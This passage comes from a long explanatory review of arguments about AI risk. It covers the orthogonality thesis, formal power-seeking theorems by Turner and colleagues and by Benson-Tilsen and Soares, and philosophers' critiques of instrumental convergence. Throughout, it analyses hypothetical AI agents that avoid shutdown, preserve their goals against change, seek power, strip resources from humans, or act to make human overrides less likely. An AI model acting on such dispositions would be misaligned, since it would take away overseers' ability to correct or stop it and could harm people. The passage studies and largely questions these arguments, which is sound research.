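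Taylor's most intuitive argument is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and that a more intelligent agent will revise its ideas about what exists. An agent that wants paperclips may discover that its best physics has no natural category for them. It then has to translate the old goal into new terms, and she doubted that there is a satisfactory way to do this.

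Another argument starts from the fact that different beliefs and values can produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and is choosing between an umbrella and a sunhat. Let R be an option's utility if it rains and S its utility if the sun shines, so its expected utility is R/2 + S/2. Now change the probability of rain to 2/3 and halve each option's utility in the rain. The expected utility becomes 2/3 × R/2 + 1/3 × S = R/3 + S/3, which is two-thirds of what it was for every option, so the agent makes the same choice.

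Taylor inferred that if intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. She considered this one of her weaker arguments. An obvious problem is that an observer may be unable to separate an agent's beliefs from its values even if the agent stores them separately.

She also argued that agents with little intelligence can't come close to maximizing expected utility, because the calculations are too hard, while money pumps push very intelligent agents toward it. If so, the kind of values an agent has would depend on its intelligence. The claim about very intelligent agents relies on the coherence argument, so it has the gap Thornley found in that argument.

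Another argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Its probabilities for statements that no proof can settle may end up at almost any value, which is evidence against convergence. But they change as the method does more reasoning, so they don't resemble a fixed final goal.

Taylor acknowledged that the arguments on both sides, including hers, were not mathematically rigorous. She guessed that intelligence and values are roughly 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but she wasn't sure what question she was answering. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Another critic thought a theory that couldn't specify the angle gave no reason to stop treating the two as orthogonal in practice.

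Her argument mostly does not dispute what kinds of minds are possible. She thought the weak form of the thesis was in doubt, but when a reader asked why she rejected full convergence, she answered that something like a paperclip maximizer seemed possible and coherent. She also did not claim that a superintelligence would be good. If she is right, people may find it harder to pass their values on to a much more intelligent successor, because those values may not survive the increase in intelligence.

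A later writer on LessWrong went further in Land's direction. They granted that a paperclip maximizer could exist, but expected competition to favor machines that value intelligence itself, because translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics takes effort. The writer admitted that a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once if it could then suppress all its rivals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects, on biological grounds, the separation of intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent in animals. Applying the argument to AI would require showing that training ties a machine's abilities to its values in a similar way, and that those values are ones we would like.

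*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot behavior based on science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to the thesis. It argues that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. Such results can be evidence that intelligence and goals are not independent in the systems people have trained so far, but they can't show that a different kind of system is impossible. A machine might also use common sense to predict what people want without wanting the same things.

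### How much the possibility version supports

The possibility claim holds up fairly well against these objections, unless something like the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. The buildability claim is plausible but less secure. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano gave some weight to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Those goals might not include any that are friendly to humans, so it could be bad for us if orthogonality is false. The independence claim has much less support.

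The surviving version does answer the claim that we can rely on a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent. Tarsney uses it to argue, roughly, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If most possible goals favor seeking power, then before releasing such a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

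Häggström tried to draw a little more from the orthogonality thesis, arguing that because we can't be certain the Tall Order is true, the risk of catastrophe is greater than zero and the standard argument's conclusion stands. He added that he didn't mean a tiny risk, and put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. But he gave his reasons for that figure in a separate book, and the orthogonality thesis can't justify moving from "greater than zero" to 10%.

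## Attempts to prove instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis leaves open what an AI with an arbitrary goal would do. Omohundro and Bostrom answered that question with the argument for instrumental convergence, which they made entirely in words. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to turn the argument into a theorem.

### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) responds to people who thought a powerful AI would leave humanity alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are so abundant that such an AI would have no reason to compete with humans for them.

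Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions are available only if it allocates resources there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a number to each region's final state, adds up the numbers, and picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same number to every state of that region.

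Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live, and can extract resources from it and eventually recover whatever resources it used to do so. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to build but later produce at least that much. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this kind of extraction a "cheap lunch". They prove that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves unused, at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the extracted resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

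An agent that cares slightly about the region may still extract its resources. Suppose the best total value it can get elsewhere is 100 without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the value it assigns to the human region can vary by at most 20, the gain of 30 outweighs anything it could lose there, so every optimal plan still extracts resources. If that value can vary by 40, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may leave the region alone.

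The proofs are short because, in this model, extra resources never remove an option. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

The model does clarify what someone like Tipler has to show, which is that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yielded. The asteroid belt may have more energy than Earth, but the agent could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that stripping Earth would be a net loss, given that each square meter of land gets about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, the agent in their model trades with humans only as long as trade gets it more than force would.

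Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible. If it doesn't care about the humans' region and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it does care, almost every bit there ends up either burned or a 1. Humans who wanted some other pattern don't get it in either case. But this assumes that what humans want is unrelated to what the agent wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take that assumption from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and do not derive it.

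The model has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The agent finds the best plan with certainty, which no real system could do. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model represents self-preservation only crudely, through a rule that the agent loses its ability to act if some region enters a certain state. And although the theorems cover any agent that cares little enough about the human region, they don't establish what share of possible goals would make an agent care that little.

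### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to say something about that share. One co-author, Shah, had argued that coherence alone doesn't make an AI dangerous.

They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states, a set of actions, and a fixed rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in and collects a reward that depends only on that state. This limit on the reward rules out utility functions that depend on the whole history, like the one Shah gave his twitching robot.

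A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how patient the agent is. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so if γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps from now is worth 1 today. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

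They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect under R if it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

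Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, its average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move permanently to one other state, it will choose the state with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three such options, the average is 3/4.

### What "most" means

This measure depends on which reward functions we average over. If we are certain that the agent gets a reward only for being shut down, being shut down gives it the most power possible. Turner and colleagues avoid this choice by counting relabelings.

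A reward function that gives 5 to one state, 2 to another and 0 to a third has six relabelings, one for each way of assigning those numbers to the three states. A claim such as "going right is better than going left" holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabelings make right strictly better as make left strictly better. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because an even split is enough, although the paper also gives conditions under which the split is uneven for at least one reward function.

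One of the two main theorems applies at any discount rate. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, everything it could do on the left has an exact counterpart on the right, and it can reach each side only by choosing it at the fork. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions. If the agent also can't return to the fork after going left, going right leads to at least as much power for most reward functions.

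The proof takes any reward function that makes left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right, which makes right strictly better. Each relabeling that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so those that favor left can't be a majority.

The other theorem is about an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, which could be one state or a cycle of states that it repeats forever. Suppose two sets of possible endings have no states in common, and the larger set has a counterpart for every ending in the smaller one. Then for most reward functions it is optimal to finish in the larger set. This theorem applies to many more environments, because the routes to the endings don't have to match.

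Its main application is to shutdown. An agent that someone has switched off stays in one state forever, so shutdown is a single ending. If there are other states where the agent could stay forever, then for most reward functions it is best to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means immediate death. Staying alive leaves thousands of endings open, so for most reward functions it is best not to go left, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's real score.

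Power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options.

### A shutdown example

Suppose an agent can move from its starting state to any of four end states and must then stay there. One of these is shutdown. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous range, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one reward function in four.

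We get the same answer by counting relabelings. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can go to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, a patient agent avoids shutdown. As we add end states, the share that favors shutdown falls:

| End states, including shutdown | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best | Power of the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.67 |
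| 4 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 |

The last column assumes rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1. On the same assumption, the power of the shutdown state is always 0.5.

These percentages depend on how we describe the world. Suppose that, in the case with four end states, we distinguish three ways of being shut down, according to which room the robot is in when it shuts down. There are now six end states, three of them shutdowns, and some kind of shutdown is best half the time. An AI that stays on can presumably bring about many more outcomes than one that is off, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

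The 25% figure is also not the probability that an AI with four options will accept shutdown, for the reason Garfinkel gave with his airplane windows. If designers make shutdown the best outcome whenever someone presses the button, the table is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabelings may be more likely than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

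### From the model to the world

The 2021 theorems are about optimal policies, and in a complicated environment no agent is close to optimal. One possible policy is to choose the winning lottery ticket, so by the paper's main definition you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues discuss this example in an appendix, where they propose an alternative definition of power based on the best policy an agent knows about.

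The agent also has to see the complete state of its world, which is rarely possible outside a game. The theorems require exact counterparts, which are harder to find in an environment with irregular random events. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases but left showing this to future work.

Even within the model, the action that leads to more power isn't always better. The paper gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The more powerful position has an extra option, but the agent usually wants one of the others and can reach it more directly from the less powerful position.

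The largest gap in the argument is the step from keeping one's options open to harming others. The model contains only one agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents, and that their results "do not mathematically prove" that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

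### Agents that don't optimize

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They argue that the tendency to seek power depends on whether a decision-making process is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

In one of their examples, a process reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The process isn't maximizing anything, but five of the six settings produce B, and swapping the 1 for another number turns the setting that produces A into one that produces B. In general, if one set of outcomes is larger than another and the process is retargetable in the right way, most settings lead to the larger set. The result doesn't require the agent to observe the whole state of its world.

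Optimality matters little, as other agents in the four-state example show. An agent that seeks the lowest reward picks shutdown whenever shutdown has the 1, which is again six of the 24 relabelings. Another agent might accept any reward of at least 3 and choose at random between the two states that qualify. Shutdown qualifies in half of the relabelings, and the agent then picks it half the time, so the chance of shutdown is still one in four.

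Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" process that chooses A whatever its setting. It isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If A is shutdown, this process is an agent that always lets people switch it off, and the theorem doesn't rule out building one. A system looks more like the retargetable processes than the stubborn one if developers can redirect it to almost any task by changing its training, and its willingness to shut down changes with the task.

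The result still depends on counting settings. Turner himself has called it unrealistic to assume that if people might specify some goal, they might equally specify any relabeling of it.

### Goals that survive training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly addressed this. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

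A variant of the four-state example shows why training might not help. Suppose the agent trains in ten other states and never visits the four end states. Training rules out goals that give the wrong values to those ten states, but the goals that remain can give any values to the end states. If we weight those goals evenly, shutdown is best for one in four of them, just as it was without training.

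This argument is better than one about arbitrary goals because it accounts for designers' influence on what an AI learns. But any claim about what is "likely" still needs some way of weighting the goals that remain, and real training may not weight them evenly. If developers have trained a system to stop when told to in ten familiar situations, we would expect that training to affect what it does in an eleventh, at least somewhat. The size of the effect depends on how neural networks generalize, which we can study by testing whether trained systems avoid shutdown.

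Most philosophers who have examined these results are unconvinced that they predict much. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges both the model with regions and Turner's theorems. Tarsney offers a decision-theoretic alternative and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner became one of the harshest critics of his own theorems. He came to think they were about the wrong thing, though he never said the proofs contained errors.

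Ngo had raised a similar objection with Turner early in the work. He argued that an optimal policy for the real world would be impossibly complicated and more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that studying such policies could leave people understanding real agents less well than before. Turner replied that one has to start with a simple model, as a physicist might treat a cow as a sphere. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been a serious mistake.

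Turner's other reason was that the 2021 paper treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In most modern reinforcement learning, reward is a number that determines how strongly each experience changes the network. A network trained this way may do things that earn reward without having reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits may still sit on command after the biscuits stop. If so, a theorem about which actions are optimal for a reward function doesn't show what an agent trained on that function will try to do. Turner thought the 2021 paper made this mistake very badly and the 2022 paper less so. He still thought the theorems were interesting when applied to goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan.

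Turner was blunter in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), where he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of this confusion about reward. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited his two papers as evidence.

Turner has since disputed a stronger claim made by some defenders of the classical arguments, that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with an AI's psychology. Most plans that would achieve some very ambitious aim may be dangerous, but an AI doesn't pick at random from those that would work, and one that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that isn't. He thinks his theorems support this point, because each of them needs an assumption about how the agent gets from a goal to a choice.

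Turner's 2024 essay was mainly about language models trained to predict text and then adjusted lightly using human feedback. A reader asked instead about an AI trained for a very long time to achieve certain outcomes, until it pursues outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", but didn't think it would obviously end in disaster.

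## Philosophers' tests of instrumental convergence

Turner lost confidence in his theorems mainly because they treat reward as an agent's goal. Several philosophers raise an objection that would hold even if reward were the goal. They think the results on instrumental convergence, whether argued in words or proved mathematically, are weaker than the case for catastrophe requires.

### Three claims about power

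Thorstad objected to Bostrom's step from Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) to Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue it). The case for catastrophe needs a third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob also shows that pursuing something is different from pursuing it by any means. He pursues money, since he hopes to be paid every month. But very few people rob banks, and fewer still try to gain total control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

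The natural reply is that people have other values that restrain them and an AI might not. Thorstad wants an argument that an AI would lack such values. The usual argument is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. But an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned in this sense, and it is no cause for worry. For a catastrophe, the AI must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that this harm hardly counts.

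Thorstad doubts that the standard examples support anything so extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad proposed this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and explained that the point of curing cancer is to reduce suffering. This is decent evidence that language models take instructions less literally than Russell's machine does, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it has a chance to act, because a system can give the right answer about ethics without caring about ethics.

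### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions it is best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad has three objections to their theorems.

He first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. A result about shutdown is a good answer to someone who says we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the AI would try. It also doesn't help to say that agents seek power in the paper's sense, which is the ability to achieve a range of goals, because an agent could seek that kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

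Thorstad next objects that the threat would be too easy to remove. In an example from Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down. Each room offers further choices, while shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. It can move between any two of these states in one step, but it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep.

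In the earlier example, the agent had four end states, and shutdown was best for one reward function in four. If we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 97 states, a patient agent has 100 places where it could settle, and the best one is in Dreamland for 97% of reward functions. By the same reasoning that led us to expect AI systems to resist shutdown, we should now expect nearly all of them to go to Dreamland.

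If this conclusion is right, we could deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Critics will probably reply that an intelligent agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, and would value them about equally. Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy for that reply. But if it is correct, the number of states doesn't matter much, and we can't infer that an AI will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

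A defender could say that the states outside Dreamland really differ from one another, unlike the sheep-counting ones. But the differences matter only if the AI cares about them, and the coherence argument needed much the same premise.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. The environment with two rooms has eight states: the starting point, shutdown, and three states in each room. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2, two on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. It will shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right, it will go right. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state on the left can make it go left. Most rearrangements make the agent avoid shutdown, but the original agent still shuts down because it acts on the values it has.

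The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, perhaps because its designers had trained it slightly differently. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and helping her comes out best in only six. That doesn't show that he could easily have preferred crime. Adding more crimes to the list would make the share smaller without making him more dangerous.

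This example works because we know something about how people acquire their values. We know less about how training would shape a superintelligence's values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need only an imperfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be so, but the orthogonality thesis allows it to reach that conclusion and not care. His objection is a good reason not to estimate the odds by counting possible values, but it doesn't establish that the odds are low.

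### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow granted Bostrom much more. He assumed that a superintelligence, which he called Sia, would have desires, and that unless people planned carefully, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He then used decision theory to work out what Sia would probably do.

In his model, Sia's desires assign a utility to each "world", his term for a complete way things could turn out. We don't know these utilities, but we make three assumptions about them: the expected value is the same for every world, each utility is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and learning one world's utility gives us no information about the others. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

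Gallow insisted that the description of a world include what Sia did. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to harvest our atoms, and he didn't want to rule that out in advance.

For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, so if its only choice is whether to protect itself, there is a 50% chance that it will. But Gallow found that when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some choices are more likely than others.

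One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, Gallow also assumed that the number for each world comes from the same bell curve. The spread of our estimate of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. An act with one certain result gives 1, and an act with four equally likely results gives √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. A wider spread makes it more likely that the act will be the best one available, and also more likely that it will be the worst.

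Suppose, for example, that Sia has three acts to choose from. One leads to a known world, and each of the others could lead to any of a huge number of worlds with equal probability. The uncertain acts are both worth almost exactly the average value of a world. The certain act has an even chance of being worth more than that, so Sia chooses it about half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time.

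Sia is also biased toward keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. It has three possible futures, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If each future is equally likely to be the one it now wants most, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. Gallow considered desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he didn't claim that it holds in every decision.

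The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favorite, so Sia turns it down 90% of the time.

None of these amounts to a desire for power. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a bias toward having more choices makes Sia more likely to play than to stay safe, even though playing could kill it.

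It isn't clear that the biases favor getting rid of people, either. Other agents tend to force decisions on Sia, so a world without humans might give it fewer choices. If Sia made itself more intelligent, it could leave more to chance, because it can't predict what it would do afterwards. Gallow also points out that something can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

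The Russian roulette result depends heavily on letting Sia care about anything at all. A world where Sia stays safe from the start is different from one where Sia plays a round and then stays safe, so the values Sia places on them are unrelated. A machine that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to play. Shah's twitching robot is a similar case, since almost any behavior can serve a goal about the whole history of the world. Gallow's results are good evidence that rationality alone doesn't produce power-seeking, but they are less informative about agents with goals closer to those people usually have in mind.

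One reader objected that Gallow's models contain nothing like resource acquisition, where an agent puts itself in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, and that he started with single choices to explain the main ideas before extending them to sequences. This is a fair defense of his method, but we still need an account of what it means for an agent to be in a better position.

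### Tarsney's partial defense

Tarsney proposed a definition of power in 2025. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses, at others chance determines what happens, and each branch ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy for the tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

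Like Gallow, Tarsney assumes that we know almost nothing about what the agent wants. Its utilities are random, no outcome gets special treatment, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent of one another. He then defines three strengths of convergence. Given a choice between more power and less, a random agent might be at least as likely to choose more as less, strictly more likely to choose more, or practically certain to choose more.

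The answer depends on what "a wider range" means, and Tarsney considers four definitions:

| One position gives more power than another if it offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| All the same lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose it |
| All the same lotteries, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | Practically certain to choose it |
| A wider range in the first sense, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
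| A wider range in the second sense, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose it |

Suppose one position lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between A, B and C. If C is its favorite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the second position. Otherwise both positions offer its favorite, so it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the second position with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

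For the second definition, suppose an agent faces three outcomes, each with a one-in-three chance whatever it does. In a better position, it could raise the probability of any one outcome to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another would choose the better position.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, while a surviving agent can presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing and will usually have others to choose from. Free information can't reduce an agent's range of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy may widen the range in every direction, although he admits that this requires considerable idealization.

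Gallow argued that if we define power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it is uninteresting to say that power is useful, because birthday candles are also useful if you give nothing up to have them. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but he points out that they imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some risk or sacrifice to reach it.

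Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival mostly because they count outcomes differently. Gallow's imagined agent, Sia, might care whether a situation came about because it did nothing or because it was destroyed. If so, these are different outcomes, and Sia can't reach all of them by surviving. Tarsney's argument works only if they count as the same outcome. That is probably reasonable for an AI that wants paperclips, but it is another assumption about what the agent cares about.

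### When we can't rank the options

Real choices usually involve giving something up, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, such as one based on a score, can deal with this if random agents must be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and more likely when it ranks strictly higher.

His proof uses two kinds of power that suit different agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

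An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The veto guarantees it a utility of 1, while promoting an outcome gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets only 1/3 from the veto but 1/2 from promoting its favorite. Unless we know which kind of agent is more likely, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose. Any ranking must therefore leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents do.

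The problem mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximizer can't do better than that, and it would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive.

To estimate roughly how attractive absolute power is to an agent, suppose there are 100 outcomes and the agent's utilities for them are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, its favorite outcome is worth about 0.99 and its least favorite about 0.01. Suppose the agent gets its favorite outcome if it wins absolute power, its least favorite if it tries and fails, and a random one, worth about 0.5, if it doesn't try. It should then try if its chance of success is better than even. If it expects something worth 0.9 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 91%.

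So the prediction is strongest for an AI with a good chance of total control and poor prospects otherwise. If future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, seeking power will be risky and will rule out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what they would do. His partial defense therefore depends on whether one system is likely to pull far ahead of everyone else, a question Garfinkel had raised.

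Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves it to others to work out when an agent would gain by disempowering the rest.

### Reasons and timing

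In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the idea of promoting a goal, which the argument usually takes for granted. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes. We need to know what promoting a goal involves before we can conclude that nearly any superintelligence has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

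Sharadin argues that accounts based on probability and accounts based on how an act fits a goal both undermine the alarming conclusion. He also observes that philosophers have often used convergent reasons to reach more cheerful conclusions. On one reading of Kant, for example, people have a reason to help one another because anyone, whatever their goals, might need help.

A defender may not need an account of promotion, since Gallow and Tarsney both predict choices directly from expected utility. Even a successful argument about reasons would leave Thorstad's third claim unproved, because an agent can have a reason to do something and still do something else.

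Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject goal preservation, the item that Gallow found most plausible. On their view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. A paperclip maximizer that switches to wanting staples no longer has the goal of making paperclips, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. The convergence thesis is only about choosing means, so it doesn't address whether the agent should have changed its ends.

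The obvious reply is that the machine still wants paperclips when it decides whether to switch goals, and can foresee that switching will mean fewer of them. This works if its present goal covers what happens after it drops that goal. One LessWrong commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought AI systems would plausibly have goals like this, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. Another commenter thought the dispute was about words, and that the systems to fear are those that want something incompatible with human values in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder.

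These replies seem right about the danger. But the first is a claim about what people are likely to build, so it needs evidence about that.

### Nothing from nothing

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney agree that power, in at least some sense, would be useful for many goals, but that this doesn't imply catastrophe without further assumptions about the goals AI systems will have and the situations they will face. Thorstad sums up the lesson he takes from Gallow as "nothing from nothing". Sharadin likewise thinks that convergence arguments by themselves shouldn't scare us.

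The philosophers differ in how much concern they think is left. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. By that standard, Gallow's even odds between two acts are not very comforting if one of the acts is a catastrophe. But a real AI will have many options, and we can't use any of these models to work out how many of them are catastrophic. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument.

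Some recent work tries to supply the missing assumptions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in having people correct it. If people might override the goal, and an override would make the agent less likely to achieve it, then other things being equal the agent has an incentive to make an override less likely. Clark's argument doesn't require drawing goals at random, so it avoids Gallow's objections to how we draw them. But Clark concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

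Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, suggest making assumptions about an AI's environment instead. People might routinely destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labor, and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. They grant that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, but for their purposes, instrumental convergence only has to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

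## Is value fragile? Critics, replies and formal models

Instrumental convergence is about whether an AI would take control. How bad that would be depends on what the AI then does, and the classical case relies on Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If a machine with almost the right values would build a worthless world, its makers have to get those values nearly exact. They have much more room for error if it would build an almost perfect world.

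People often confuse this claim with two others. One is that human values are complex, meaning that no short rule captures them. *Complexity of value* states that "there isn't a simple core to normativity". Good reasoning about facts might rest on a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses, so a machine that learns them on one set of problems can use them on very different ones. If values have no such core, a machine that learns to act well on three kinds of problem may still act badly on a fourth.

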